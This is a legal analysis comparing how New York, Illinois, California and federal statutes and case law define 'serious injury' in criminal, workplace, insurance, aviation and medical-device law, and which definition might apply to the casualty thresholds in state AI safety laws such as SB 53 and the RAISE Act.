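New York has a lower and a higher grade of injury. In the New York State Senate's *Definitions of terms of general use in this chapter* (2024), from the Penal Law, "physical injury" means "impairment of physical condition or substantial pain". To be a "serious physical injury", it must also do at least one of the following:

- create a substantial risk of death, or cause death
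- cause disfigurement that is both serious and protracted
- cause protracted impairment of health
- cause protracted loss or impairment of the function of an organ

Apart from death and near-death, every harm on the list has to last, so most New York cases are about how long the effects lasted. In 2020, an appeals court said that the plain meaning of "protracted" requires effects over an "extended" period, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *Evidence of Serious Physical Injury Insufficient, Assault Second Conviction Vacated (Second Dept)* (2020).

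The standard can be strict. In *People v. Dillon*, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *Although There Was Evidence the Victim's Jaw Was Fractured, There Was Insufficient* (2024), an appeal court reduced a conviction to a lesser assault because prosecutors hadn't proved a serious physical injury. A surgeon had wired the victim's broken jaw shut, and he couldn't eat solid food for six weeks and lost about 25 pounds. Ten months later, he still had very occasional pain, similar to arthritis.

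Fractures qualify when their effects persist. In *People v. Coy* (2007), Justice Rose upheld a conviction for an attack that broke a woman's collarbone and four bones in her face. She spent about four days in intensive care, and had facial numbness and needed pain medication for more than a year. In *People v. McDuffie* (2002), the New York Appellate Division found that a victim had a serious physical injury to her arm, which still gave her trouble lifting heavy objects at the time of the trial. The outcome might well have been different if she had regained full use of the arm within a couple of months.

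Courts have counted some gunshot wounds as serious injuries but not others. In *People v Garland* (2018), a New York Court of Appeals case, doctors left bullet fragments in a 15-year-old bystander's thigh because removing them could have done more damage. He used crutches for about two months. Four years later his leg still bothered him and he had given up competitive sports. Five judges thought a jury could reasonably find that he had suffered a serious physical injury.

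Judge Wilson, dissenting with one colleague, pointed out that the boy had gone home from the hospital the same night and by then reported no pain. He listed lower-court cases in which injuries that sounded worse had not met the legal standard. One victim had been shot in the neck and still had fragments there. Another had been shot in the abdomen at point-blank range, but the bullet missed the major organs.

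Some prosecutions fail for lack of evidence. In a case that the New York Appellate Digest (2021) quotes, a man with a gunshot wound described its long-term effects and two circular scars. The court wanted medical records linking the effects to the shooting and evidence of what the scars looked like. *Dillon* also lacked evidence of how the injury had affected the victim's daily life. These decisions set a high standard, but they don't establish that a broken jaw or a bullet in the leg can never be a serious injury.

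New York lawmakers have considered a much wider definition. A bill from the 2009–10 session, posted on the New York State Senate's website, would have deleted "protracted" and added extreme pain and the loss of a mental faculty. It would also have let prosecutors prove a serious physical injury by showing that the victim had surgery, received a course of treatment or was admitted to a hospital. The current law includes none of these changes.

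### Great bodily harm in Illinois

Illinois criminal law makes a battery aggravated if it causes "great bodily harm", but doesn't define the term. In *People v. Mays* (1982), the Illinois Supreme Court described ordinary "bodily harm" as physical pain or damage to the body, such as cuts, bruises or scrapes, whether temporary or permanent. In *People v. Figures* (1991), an appeal court held that great bodily harm must be more serious than that. Illinois judges look at the injury the victim received rather than the treatment that followed, and they don't require a hospital stay or a permanent disability.

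Other states define the same phrase more specifically. In *Cross*, Justice Corrigan quoted Wisconsin's definition of "great bodily harm", which includes a substantial risk of death, serious permanent disfigurement, and permanent or protracted loss of function. A healed fracture that would be a question for the jury in Illinois could easily fail to meet Wisconsin's definition, unless it counted as "other serious bodily injury", the definition's last category.

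Illinois shows that a legal system can function with an undefined phrase for grave injury. But its courts have three things that a developer writing a risk assessment under the AI laws does not: a victim whose injury a doctor can describe, a jury to decide whether it was severe enough, and a long line of appeals that shows roughly where the limits are.

### Federal law and weapons of mass destruction

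The federal statute on tampering with consumer products, 18 U.S.C. 1365, defines a low and a high grade of injury. The lower grade, "bodily injury", includes cuts, bruises, burns, physical pain, illness and any other injury to the body, "no matter how temporary". If a court used that definition for the reporting rules in the AI laws, a developer would have to report a loss of control that gave one person a bruise.

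The high grade is "serious bodily injury", a term federal assault law also uses. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Assault Resulting in Serious Bodily Injury* lists four alternatives: a substantial risk of death, extreme physical pain, protracted and obvious disfigurement, or protracted loss or impairment of a body part, organ or mental faculty. This definition is similar to New York's but wider, because extreme pain is enough even if it is brief, and because it mentions mental faculties, which New York's doesn't.

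Federal judges use a broader definition than the one in the statute when they calculate sentences. Under the sentencing guidelines, an injury is also serious if it requires medical intervention "such as surgery, hospitalization, or physical rehabilitation", even if the operation is routine and the recovery complete. The guidelines put permanent or life-threatening injuries in a separate, higher category, so "serious" is the middle of three grades.

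The federal definition closest in subject to the AI laws is in 50 U.S.C. 2302, part of a 1996 law on preparing for attacks with weapons of mass destruction. It covers any weapon or device that is meant to cause, or capable of causing, "death or serious bodily injury to a significant number of people" through toxic chemicals, a disease organism or radiation. The state AI statutes combine deaths and serious injuries in much the same way, but they specify 50 people instead of "a significant number" and include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one of the possible causes.

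The 1996 definition doesn't explain "serious bodily injury" either. Section 1365 would be the natural place to look, but section 2302 doesn't refer to it. If a state court treated the federal weapons law as a model, most people who nearly died from a nerve agent would count as seriously injured, however well they recovered, because the section 1365 test includes a substantial risk of death, but someone who spent a week at home with a bad cough probably wouldn't.

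### One broken arm

Suppose an explosion throws a woman to the ground and breaks her forearm. A doctor sets the bone and sends her home the same day. She wears a cast for six weeks, does no physical therapy, and has full use of the arm after three months. The table ranks the criminal-law definitions from widest to narrowest by how readily each would cover her injury.

| Definition | Main test | Does her arm count? |
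|---|---|---|
| Federal "bodily injury" | Any injury to the body, however temporary | Yes |
| New York "physical injury" | Impaired physical condition or substantial pain | Yes |
| California "serious bodily injury" | Serious impairment of physical condition; fractures are an example | Very likely |
| California "great bodily injury" | More than minor or moderate harm | A jury could go either way |
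| Illinois "great bodily harm" | Graver than the harm in an ordinary battery | A jury could go either way |
| Federal guidelines' "serious bodily injury" | Extreme pain, protracted impairment, or treatment such as surgery | Doubtful without surgery or therapy |
| Federal statute's "serious bodily injury" | Risk of death, extreme pain, or protracted harm | Probably not |
| New York "serious physical injury" | Risk of death or protracted harm | Almost certainly not |

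The order in the middle is rough and would change with a different injury. A man who stops breathing after inhaling a nerve agent and recovers in two days would satisfy even New York's test, because he nearly died. A burn that caused a day of agony and then healed could satisfy the federal statute but not New York's definition. Surgery on the woman's arm would probably bring her within the federal guidelines but wouldn't be enough in New York, where the victim in *Dillon* also had an operation.

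These differences can decide whether an incident reaches the casualty threshold. If the explosion killed 10 people and left 45 others with the same kind of broken arm, the casualty count would very likely be 55 under California's definition of serious bodily injury. Under New York's definition of serious physical injury, it would be 10.

### Whether to borrow from the penal codes

The AI laws already refer to criminal law, since one route to a catastrophic risk is conduct that would be murder or assault if a person committed it. To apply that test, a judge must know what counts as assault, and a judge who looks that up in the penal code might reasonably use the code's definitions of injury too. Lawyers in each state know those definitions, and the case law contains hundreds of examples, from bruises to amputations.

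However, the reference to assault doesn't set a particular level of injury. In New York, third-degree assault requires only "physical injury". In California, an attempt to hurt someone can be assault even if it causes no injury. The list of crimes also applies to only one part of the definition of catastrophic risk. A model that gives expert help with a biological weapon falls under a different part, which doesn't mention murder or assault.

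The penal definitions are also limited in scope. New York's cover terms used in "this chapter", meaning the Penal Law, and the RAISE Act is in the General Business Law. California's definition of great bodily injury begins "As used in this section". These definitions therefore don't automatically apply to the AI laws, though a court can still look to them for guidance.

The more basic difficulty is that criminal law grades injuries in order to grade blame. Section 12022.7 requires the defendant to have inflicted the injury personally, and in *Cross* the court held that taking the girl to the hospital for an abortion didn't make her stepfather responsible for inflicting it. The section now treats a person who supplies illegal drugs as having personally inflicted any great bodily injury the user suffers from them. Concern with blame also affects how courts judge severity. In *Escobar* and *Cross*,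 the Supreme Court of California considered, among other things, whether the harm went beyond what victims of the same crime ordinarily suffer. That test doesn't help in counting the casualties of a chemical attack, because there is no ordinary level of harm to compare their injuries with.

Criminal courts also assess injuries after they happen, one victim at a time, using medical records and testimony, whereas the casualty threshold usually requires predicting injuries to many people. A developer might estimate from past explosions how many people would break a bone, but it would be much harder to predict how many would still be in pain ten months later, or how many of the fractures juries would consider "great bodily injury".

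Some criminal laws also require predictions about injury. New York defines a "dangerous instrument" as something "readily capable of causing death or other serious physical injury", and California punishes assault by force "likely to produce great bodily injury". The federal definition of a weapon of mass destruction is similarly forward-looking. But these laws concern whether a weapon or a blow could gravely harm someone, or an unspecified number of people. A prosecutor can prove that a machete is dangerous without estimating whether it would seriously injure more than 50 people.

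A test based on duration would be hard to apply under the AI laws, even after a real attack. A developer may have to count the seriously injured before its incident report is due, which is within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Nobody can know that soon whether a broken jaw will have protracted effects. Doctors could offer a prognosis, but the developer would have to get one for dozens of strangers. California's definition of serious bodily injury would be far easier to use because hospitals can count fractures and concussions within a day or two.

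Borrowing the definition from each state's penal code would also give the same wording three meanings. The explosion with 10 deaths and 45 broken arms could then count as a catastrophe in California and fall far short of the threshold in New York, while in Illinois the result could depend on the jury. A company would have to assess the same model against three thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with New York's decision to copy California's approach.

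For these reasons, a court would do better to treat the penal definitions as evidence of what people mean by a grave injury than to adopt one of them whole. They all cover the worst cases, such as a lost limb or a nearly fatal wound, and all exclude small bruises from the higher grades of injury. Of the three states' definitions, California's "serious bodily injury" is probably the most useful guide, because it contains the word "serious", gives concrete examples and doesn't generally require the harm to last. But it can't settle every case, and SB 53 omits the word "bodily".

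The case for borrowing the criminal-law meaning is stronger for "serious physical injury", the phrase in the RAISE Act's 24-hour rule for urgent reports, because New York's Penal Law uses exactly the same term. If the penal meaning applied, an incident that threatened to break people's jaws, without endangering their lives or causing lasting harm, wouldn't trigger the 24-hour deadline. But California's 24-hour rule also uses the phrase, and it matches neither of the two main terms in California's Penal Code. New York modeled its law on California's, so the match with its own Penal Law may be a coincidence.

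## Serious injury in workplace safety law

An employer in California normally has eight hours to report a serious injury, which is far too little time to learn whether its effects will last. Workplace safety law therefore relies mostly on events that a manager can find out about the same day, such as a hospital admission or an amputation. These tests are much easier to apply than the penal definitions, but hospital practice affects which injuries count.

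### California's reporting rule

California's Labor Code has a definition very close to the wording of SB 53. Section 6302, in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, defines a "serious injury or illness" as a work-related injury or illness that does at least one of the following:

- requires inpatient hospitalization (formal admission to a hospital), other than for medical observation or diagnostic testing
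- involves an amputation
- involves the loss of an eye
- causes "any serious degree of permanent disfigurement"

The definition also names silicosis and silica-related lung cancer, which workers can get from breathing fine stone dust. It leaves out accidents on public roads, except in construction zones. A separate category, "serious exposure", covers contact with a dangerous substance that could later cause death or serious harm.

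Employers report these injuries, along with deaths, to California's Division of Occupational Safety and Health (Cal/OSHA). They have eight hours from when they know of the injury or would have known "with diligent inquiry", according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Reporting Work-Connected Fatalities and Serious Injuries*. In exigent circumstances, the limit is 24 hours after the incident. The report should include the nature of the injury and the injured person's current location, if the employer has that information. Police and fire departments that respond to a serious workplace accident must also notify Cal/OSHA.

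The California Department of Industrial Relations' one-page guide, *When to Report Work-Related Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), reduces these rules to a flowchart of six yes-or-no questions, including whether the worker died, was admitted to a hospital, or lost an eye. A "yes" to any of them makes the injury or illness reportable. Only the question about disfigurement requires much judgment about how bad the injury is.

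Most of the present wording dates from 2019, though the legislature added the two silica diseases later. Before the 2019 change, according to Justia, a hospital stay counted only if it lasted more than 24 hours, and the definition covered the loss of "any member of the body" rather than amputation. *California Assembly Bill AB1805* (2019) removed the 24-hour minimum, excluded stays for diagnostic testing and added the loss of an eye. Haynes Boone's *Things Are Getting Serious for California Employers*, a law firm's summary, reports that the bill analysis described dropping the minimum as a way to give employers clarity. Employers no longer have to predict whether a patient will stay longer than 24 hours. Los Angeles County's *Reporting of Serious Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), a safety bulletin, tells managers that hospitalization "for any period of time" now counts.

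The 2019 bill also ended an exclusion for injuries caused by certain crimes. The older definition would have been a very poor model for a law about weapons, because it might have excluded some victims of workplace attacks, however badly they were hurt.

*Kenyon Plastering of Southern California, Inc*, a 2025 ruling from the California Occupational Safety and Health Appeals Board, applied the rule to a cleaner who tripped on a curb at a San Diego building site during her lunch break and broke her lower leg near the ankle. She left by ambulance and spent four days in the hospital. The company learned the day after the accident that she would need surgery, but it never reported the accident. Everyone agreed that the injury was serious, but the company argued that she was on an unpaid break in a parking area it didn't control. The judge upheld the minimum penalty of $5,000.

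The judge quoted the old 24-hour wording, which the state had already replaced, but this made no difference because the stay lasted four days. The judge also collected the board's earlier rulings on uncertain cases. The definition gives "objective guidance" on what a serious injury is, but an employer can't always wait for the hospital and may have to report as soon as a qualifying stay is "either required or substantially probable". It should resolve any doubt in favor of reporting.

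### The federal rules

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses a similar list. Its regulation 1904.39, published in eCFR as *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, requires employers to report a death within 8 hours and an inpatient hospitalization, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. A hospitalization counts only if the hospital or clinic formally admits the person as an inpatient for treatment or care. Like California's rule, the federal rule excludes stays only for observation or testing. Disfigurement isn't on the federal list.

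Under the federal rule, losing a fingertip counts as an amputation even if no bone is lost, as does losing a finger that surgeons later reattach. A severed ear or a scalping is reportable only if a hospital admits the victim. A hospitalization is reportable only if it happens within 24 hours of the incident, and a death only if it happens within 30 days. If the release of a germ counts as the incident, a worker who breathed it in on Monday and entered the hospital on Thursday would fall outside the rule. Anyone who borrowed the federal test for the AI laws would have to drop the 24-hour limit, or the test would exclude many victims of a biological weapon.

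Federal law once had a casualty threshold for reporting workplace hospitalizations. Employers had to report them only when an event put three or more workers in the hospital, according to OSHA's *Reporting Fatalities and Severe Injuries/Illnesses*. Since 2015, they have had to report the hospitalization of even one worker.

Employers must also keep a log of much less serious harm. eCFR's *General recording criteria*, regulation 1904.7, requires an entry for any work-related injury or illness that leads to a day off work, restricted duties, a transfer to another job, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. The regulation lists every treatment that counts as first aid. The list includes closing a cut with a butterfly bandage but not with stitches, so the employer must record a cut that needs even one stitch. Broken bones, punctured eardrums, cancer and chronic irreversible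 diseases always go in the log once a health professional has diagnosed them, even if the worker needs no treatment.

Far more injuries are recordable than reportable. OSHA's *2024 Annual Report of work-related severe injuries and illnesses* counts 9,034 reports of severe injury in 2024. Of these, 7,327 involved a hospitalization, 2,426 an amputation and two the loss of an eye; some reports involved more than one of these. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) estimates 2,488,400 recordable cases in private industry for the same year.

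The two figures don't cover the same workers. OSHA's includes only about half of the country's workforce, since many states run their own programs. Doubling OSHA's figure gives roughly 18,000 severe injuries, still less than 1 percent of the recordable cases. OSHA warns that employers underreport and that its data aren't statistically representative, but only an enormous error could explain a difference this large.

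A definition between the two could count an injury as serious if it kept someone off work for at least a day. In 2025, about 842,500 of the 2,414,200 recordable cases in private industry met that definition. It would cover about a third of recordable cases, and many times more people than the hospital test does.

The choice of definition could decide whether a single disaster meets the casualty threshold. Suppose an explosion kills 5 people and injures 130, of whom 30 were admitted to a hospital and 100 went home with stitches or simple fractures. The casualty total is 35 if only injuries requiring hospital admission count as serious, and 135 if every recordable injury does.

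### Injuries that haven't happened yet

Reporting rules apply after an accident, whereas the AI laws are mostly about risk. The nearest workplace equivalent is California's rule on "serious violations", in section 6432 of the Labor Code. Cal/OSHA can presume that a violation is serious if the agency shows a "realistic possibility" that the hazard could cause death or "serious physical harm". Nobody has to have been hurt, so an inspector who finds a saw without a guard can consider how it might injure someone's hand.

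California's *AB 2774* (2010) introduced the definition of serious physical harm. The current version, on FindLaw, includes inpatient hospitalization other than for observation, the loss of any member of the body, serious permanent disfigurement, and silicosis or silica-related lung cancer. It also includes impairments that leave a body part or organ "permanently and significantly reduced in efficiency", which can include second-degree burns, crushing injuries, respiratory illnesses and broken bones if they are severe enough.

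This definition can affect the size of a penalty. According to the California State Auditor's *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* (2025), the base penalty is $18,000 for a serious violation and $1,000 to $2,000 for a general one.

The table applies the four workplace tests to some common injuries, assuming that each happened at work.

| Injury | California "serious injury or illness" | Federal severe injury report | California "serious physical harm" | Federal recordable case |
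|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg, surgery, four days in the hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fingertip cut off, no admission | Very likely | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Deep cut to the face, stitched in the emergency room, serious permanent scar | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Broken forearm, set the same day, full recovery | No | No | No | Yes |
| Night in the hospital for observation only, back at work the next day | No | No | No | Probably not |

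The broken forearm would very likely count as a "serious bodily injury" under California's criminal law, which lists fractures as an example. The same legislature therefore has two definitions of "serious" injury that differ on one of the most common injuries in explosions.

Section 6432 is also evidence on whether a serious injury has to last. California's legislature used the words "permanent" and "permanently" there when it wanted to require permanence, and SB 53 contains neither word. Even under section 6432, lasting harm is only one of several ways an injury can qualify, and the injury of a worker who enters the hospital for treatment and recovers completely still counts as serious.

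As a model for risk assessment, though, section 6432 has the same limit as the criminal laws on dangerous weapons. Cal/OSHA has to show that a hazard could seriously hurt someone, but it does not have to show how many people the hazard would put in the hospital.

### Whether the definition carries over

The Labor Code's definition of a serious injury does not apply to an employee's retaliation claim under SB 53, even though SB 53 put its whistleblower rules in the same code. The definitions in section 6302 begin "As used in this division", which refers to Division 5, "Safety in Employment" (Justia, *2023 California Code, Labor Code Section 6432*, 2023). The whistleblower rules are in Division 2 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The definition of serious physical harm has an even narrower scope, applying only "in this part", meaning Part 1 of Division 5.

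*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal think tank LawAI, describes the whistleblower rules as an extension of Labor Code section 1102.5, the state's general law against punishing employees who report wrongdoing. The rules are in the Labor Code for that reason, which is unrelated to injuries. If the workplace definition applied only to the Labor Code version of the casualty clause, a scenario could count as a catastrophic risk in an employee's lawsuit but not in the company's safety framework, or the other way around.

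A court that borrowed the definition anyway would have to edit it. Taken literally, it covers only work-related injuries, so it would leave out most passengers poisoned in a subway car. The exclusion for accidents on public roads would also make no sense in an AI safety statute.

The Labor Code also uses the phrase "injury or illness", while the AI laws use only "injury". A developer could argue that the legislature therefore meant to exclude illness, but the missing word is weak evidence of that. People who work with the Labor Code often use "serious injury" as shorthand for the whole phrase, and the drafters of SB 53 may have done the same. For example, the official digest of the 2019 bill mentions "the definition of serious injury", and the state's reporting rule has "Serious Injuries" in its title although it also covers illnesses.

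The workplace definition doesn't bind a court, but it is good evidence of what Californians mean by a serious injury. It comes from a safety law rather than a law that grades blame, and its wording is closer to SB 53's than anything in the Penal Code is. It also fits SB 53's stated aim of "standardized, and objective" reporting. Because the California and federal tests are so similar, a court in New York or Illinois could use much the same measure, which would keep the clause's meaning consistent across the three states.

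### Hospital admission as a measure

Hospitals know how many patients they have admitted, so a developer or a state official could often get a fair count before an incident report is due, perhaps even within the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow. A test based on hospital admission would also help employees who are considering whistleblowing. LawAI worries that the threshold is so hard to calculate that it will discourage them, and estimating hospital admissions is easier than guessing which injuries a jury would consider grave.

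The workplace list also covers two cases that the dictionary definition leaves unclear. If a man stops breathing after inhaling a nerve agent and leaves the hospital two days later, his injury counts because he needed inpatient treatment. If a woman loses a fingertip, her injury counts because it is an amputation. Neither injury has to be both dangerous and lasting.

But it can be hard to tell whether a hospital admitted a worker for treatment. AALRR's *Cal/OSHA Revises the Definition of “Serious Injury and Illness” for Reporting Requirements* lists some of the questions employers would face after the 2019 change: whether emergency room treatment counts, when observation becomes treatment, and how an employer can find out, given patients' privacy rights. In OSHA's own data, some reports don't contain enough information to confirm that the worker was admitted for treatment rather than observation,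 and none records how long the worker stayed.

The threshold can also exclude painful and frightening injuries. California's auditor examined seven workplace accidents that Cal/OSHA had decided not to inspect and had concerns about six of them, mainly because the files didn't clearly explain the decision. In some of the cases, workers had needed emergency medical treatment. State law requires an inspection only after a death or one of the most severe injuries, and an emergency room visit alone doesn't meet that standard.

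Admission also depends on the patient and the hospital, not only on the injury. A surgeon might send a healthy 25-year-old home a few hours after repairing a broken wrist but keep an 80-year-old with the same fracture for two nights. If a hospital does more of its operations as day surgery, fewer injuries from the same accident will count as serious.

Hospital capacity matters most in the kind of disaster the AI laws address. If a gas attack leaves 300 people struggling to breathe in a town with 40 free beds, doctors will have to send home or treat in corridors many patients they would normally admit. Counting only formal admissions could then put the number of serious injuries at 40, below the threshold, because the hospital had run out of beds.

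The federal rule depends on an actual admission, but California's section 6302 covers an injury that "requires" inpatient hospitalization, so it could include a patient who needed a bed and didn't get one. Someone would then have to decide which of the other 260 people needed a bed, and two doctors might well give different numbers.

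## Serious injury in insurance, transport and medical law

Car insurance, aviation and medical-device law all define the exact term "serious injury". Their definitions differ even on injuries as common as a broken nose, mostly because the laws have different purposes, such as limiting lawsuits or sending investigators to a crash site.

### Car crashes in New York

New York has a "no-fault" system for car accidents. Insurance pays an injured person's basic costs, such as medical bills and lost wages, whoever caused the crash. In return, the injured person can sue another driver for pain and suffering only after a "serious injury". The definition is in section 5102(d) of the Insurance Law, and the 2026 budget bill on the New York State Senate website contains the current version. It covers:

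- death
- loss of a fetus
- dismemberment
- any fracture
- significant disfigurement
- permanent loss of the use of an organ, body part, function or system
- a permanent limit on the use of an organ or body part, if it is "consequential"
- a "significant" limit on the use of a body function or system, even a temporary one

The same bill removed a ninth category, which lawyers call the 90/180 rule. It covered people whose temporary injury kept them from nearly all their usual activities for at least 90 of the first 180 days. Barclay Damon's *NYS Enacts Sweeping Auto Insurance Reforms Impacting Motor Vehicle Accident Claims* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that both chambers passed the bill on May 26, 2026 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that day. The shorter definition applies to every lawsuit begun on or after that date, even if the crash happened earlier.

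The governor presented a tighter threshold as one of several ways to lower insurance premiums, in an announcement reprinted in Orleans Hub's *Governor announces reforms to lower auto insurance premiums*. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers Concede on Climate Law Delay, Insurance Cap*, Uber spent nearly $10 million pushing for the package, and the state's trial lawyers lobbied heavily against it. Streetsblog NYC's *Hochul Signs Insurance Bill That Guts Crash Victims Rights* (2026) described it as a loss for people hurt in crashes. InsureReinsure's *New York Department of Financial Services Informs Insurers of Motor Vehicle Insurance* (2026) explains that in July the department told insurers to build the expected savings into their rates. The same department houses the office that will receive incident reports under the RAISE Act, so the no-fault definition may be the one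 its staff know best.

The repeal removed the category that best fits many survivors of a gas attack. Suppose a woman inhales chlorine, is too breathless to work or shop for four months, and then recovers completely. Under the 90/180 rule, she would very likely have had a serious injury. A cracked toe needs only an X-ray to qualify, but she now has to show a "significant" limit on a body function.

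The leading case on what "significant" means is *Licari v Elliott* (Jasen, 1982), decided by New York's highest court. It involved a taxi driver with a concussion, sprains and a bruised chest. He left the hospital after two hours and returned two days later for tests on his ribs, which found no damage. Twenty-four days after the crash, he was driving again, 12 hours a day and six days a week. He had a headache every two or three weeks, which aspirin relieved.

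A jury found that the plaintiff had a serious injury, but the court held that no reasonable jury could have. A "minor, mild or slight" limitation wasn't enough. The opinion also cited a woman who couldn't eat, dress or bathe without help for three weeks. She lost because three weeks was too short and she had no medical evidence that the crash had caused her disability. California's criminal law, by contrast, lists a concussion as an example of serious bodily injury.

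Jasen relied openly on the purpose of the no-fault law, which was to keep minor cases out of court and hold down premiums. The original version treated any injury as serious if its medical costs exceeded $500. Lawmakers repealed that test in 1977 because plaintiffs could reach the figure too easily. The AI laws create the opposite incentive. Under SB 53, a person hurt in a chemical attack receives no money for being counted, and the company that counts the injuries would usually prefer a lower total.

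Twenty years after *Licari*, the same court ruled on three crashes in *Toure v. Avis Rent A Car Systems, Inc* (available on FindLaw) and set out the proof a plaintiff needs. A plaintiff's own account of pain isn't enough without objective medical evidence, such as a scan. A doctor can then give the lost movement as a percentage or describe it by comparison with the normal use of that body part.

Ahmed Toure and Linda Manzano met this standard. Both had scans showing herniated discs, and their doctors connected the damage to things they could no longer do, such as lifting heavy boxes or picking up a child. Brenda Nitti did not meet it, although she had been unable to work consistently for about six months and a jury had awarded her $45,000. Her chiropractor's tests depended on what she told him about her pain, and her lawyers never put her scan report into evidence.

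New York's top court relaxed the rules somewhat in 2011. According to New York Personal Injury Law Blog's *NY Top Court Reshapes Auto Accident Law* (2011), the ruling reversed a trend of lower courts dismissing cases in which no doctor had measured the loss of movement soon after the crash.

It is reasonable to require such evidence in a lawsuit between two drivers, but a developer with 72 hours to report an incident can't get scans of 60 strangers. The fracture category would be much easier to apply in that time.

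Another weakness of using the no-fault definition here is that it has no category for people who nearly die. A man who stops breathing after inhaling a nerve agent and recovers within two days has no fracture and no permanent damage, so he would have to argue that the brief failure of his lungs was a "significant" limit on a body function. The definition also includes death, so if a court inserted it into the AI laws, "the death of, or serious injury to" would cover death twice. New York courts have sometimes counted emotional injuries too, though the definition doesn't mention them.

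### Aircraft, rockets and road statistics

Federal rules on air accidents, in eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, define a serious injury as one that does any of the following:

- requires more than 48 hours in the hospital, starting within seven days of the injury
- breaks a bone, except for simple fractures of the fingers, toes or nose
- causes severe bleeding, or nerve, muscle or tendon damage
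- involves an internal organ
- involves second- or third-degree burns, or burns of any kind on more than 5 percent of the body

If one person on a flight suffers such an injury, the event is an "aircraft accident". The operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the agency that investigates crashes, and protect the wreckage. The notice should include the numbers of people killed and seriously injured, if known.

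An operator can often find out at once about a broken leg or a bad burn, but nobody can know immediately whether a patient will stay in the hospital for more than 48 hours. The operator can apply the hospital test by the time the written report is due, within 10 days, because even a stay that starts on the seventh day passes 48 hours on the ninth. A developer reporting under SB 53 has 15 days, which is long enough to use this test. The 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois would be enough only for victims who went to the hospital soon after the incident.

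The aviation definition counts some fairly mild injuries, including second-degree burns (burns that blister) of any size. If a court applied this definition to the AI laws, an accident that left 60 people with small, blistering burns on their hands would reach the casualty threshold, though few people would call it a catastrophe.

For air safety, counting small burns is sensible. An unnecessary call to the NTSB costs very little, while a missing one could mean that investigators never see the wreckage. (The international aviation rule goes further and counts verified exposure to an infection or to harmful radiation.)

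The federal rules for commercial space launches, also in eCFR, define "casualty" as "serious injury or death." This supports adding deaths and serious injuries together under the AI laws, as a court would almost certainly do anyway. The definition also comes from a field where regulators have to consider, before a rocket takes off, the people it might hurt.

A separate part of the launch rules, eCFR's *Financial Responsibility*, covers who pays after an accident. It defines "bodily injury" to include sickness, disease, shock and mental anguish, none of which has to be serious. If the AI laws used that definition, a developer might have to report a loss of control that made one person briefly ill.

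The US Department of Transportation adopted a single national definition of serious injury for crash data because states and police forces were using different ones, which made their figures hard to compare. The AI laws could create the same difficulty if each developer chooses its own definition.

### Faulty medical devices

Makers and importers of medical devices must report certain injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the U.S. Code's *Records and reports on devices*, an injury is serious if it is life-threatening, permanently impairs a body function, permanently damages a body structure, or requires treatment to prevent such permanent harm.

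The part about treatment makes this definition much broader, because an injury can qualify even if the patient recovers completely. A broken forearm that would heal crooked unless a doctor set it probably counts, as does a broken jaw that needs surgery to work properly again. The jaw injury might not count under New York's criminal law if it healed well, because that law's definition depends on how long the harm lasts.

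The medical device statute refers only to an "injury", but the FDA's current reporting rule, in eCFR, covers a life-threatening "injury or illness". FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* describes 1992 changes to the law as adopting one definition for "serious injury/serious illness". A federal safety regulator has therefore treated illness as part of serious injury for decades. This is useful evidence for reading "injury" to include illness in the AI laws, which also use that word alone. However, the FDA was writing a detailed regulation, and a judge interpreting an AI law would have only the statute.

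These reports are meant to find faulty products. LegalFix's *Section 803.3*, a copy of the FDA's definitions, shows that the law is strict about which injuries count but requires a company to consider those to which a device "was or may have been" a factor. The company doesn't need proof that the device caused the injury, because several uncertain reports about the same heart valve might be the first sign of a fault.

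### Vaccines and drugs for emergencies

The medical law closest to the AI statutes is the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005. It concerns "countermeasures", the vaccines, drugs and equipment that governments use in a public health emergency. By April 2010, the health secretary had issued declarations under the act for products against pandemic flu, anthrax, botulism, smallpox and radiation sickness. The biological and radiological weapons that the AI laws are meant to prevent could cause several of these illnesses.

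The PREP Act protects companies and health workers from almost all lawsuits over countermeasures. The only exception, in *§ 247d–6d* of the U.S. Code, is for "death or serious physical injury" caused by willful misconduct. Congress defined "serious physical injury" there with the same three-part test, word for word, that device law uses for "serious injury", so the word "physical" makes no difference to the test in at least these two statutes. The AI laws' 24-hour reporting rule also uses the phrase "serious physical injury".

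Suing is difficult even for someone who meets the definition. The plaintiff must file in federal court in Washington, D.C., with medical records and a sworn statement from a doctor who didn't treat the patient, and must then prove willful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". These rules exist to reassure companies that might otherwise refuse to make a vaccine quickly. The injury definition serves the same purpose by further limiting who can sue, which has little to do with warning the police about an imminent attack.

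The definition would still work reasonably well for the 24-hour rule, because an emergency that threatens people's lives plainly meets it. It differs from New York's penal definition mainly on injuries that heal after necessary treatment, like the broken jaw. That difference should rarely matter for urgent reports, since an incident likely to cause such injuries is usually also likely to kill somebody.

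People whom the act prevents from suing can apply to a federal compensation fund. The fund's statute, the U.S. Code's *§ 247d–6e*, covers "serious physical injury or death" but doesn't define "serious physical injury." The three-part definition in the neighboring section applies only to that section. Congress therefore left a gap much like the one in the AI laws, and the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the fund, had to fill it.

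HRSA noted in *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program* (2010) that Congress hadn't required it to use the lawsuit definition, and it wrote a different one. The current version, in eCFR's *§ 110.3 Definitions*, begins "serious injury means serious physical injury". An injury generally counts if it "warranted hospitalization (whether or not the person was actually hospitalized)" or led to a significant loss of function or disability. A footnote to the fund's list of recognized injuries, also in eCFR, repeats the test.

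An injury can count as serious even if it doesn't last. HRSA gave the example of a person who recovers after two weeks in the hospital. Swelling or minor scarring at the injection site normally doesn't count. Some serious psychiatric conditions may count if the countermeasure caused them by physically changing the brain. The agency decides uncertain cases one by one.

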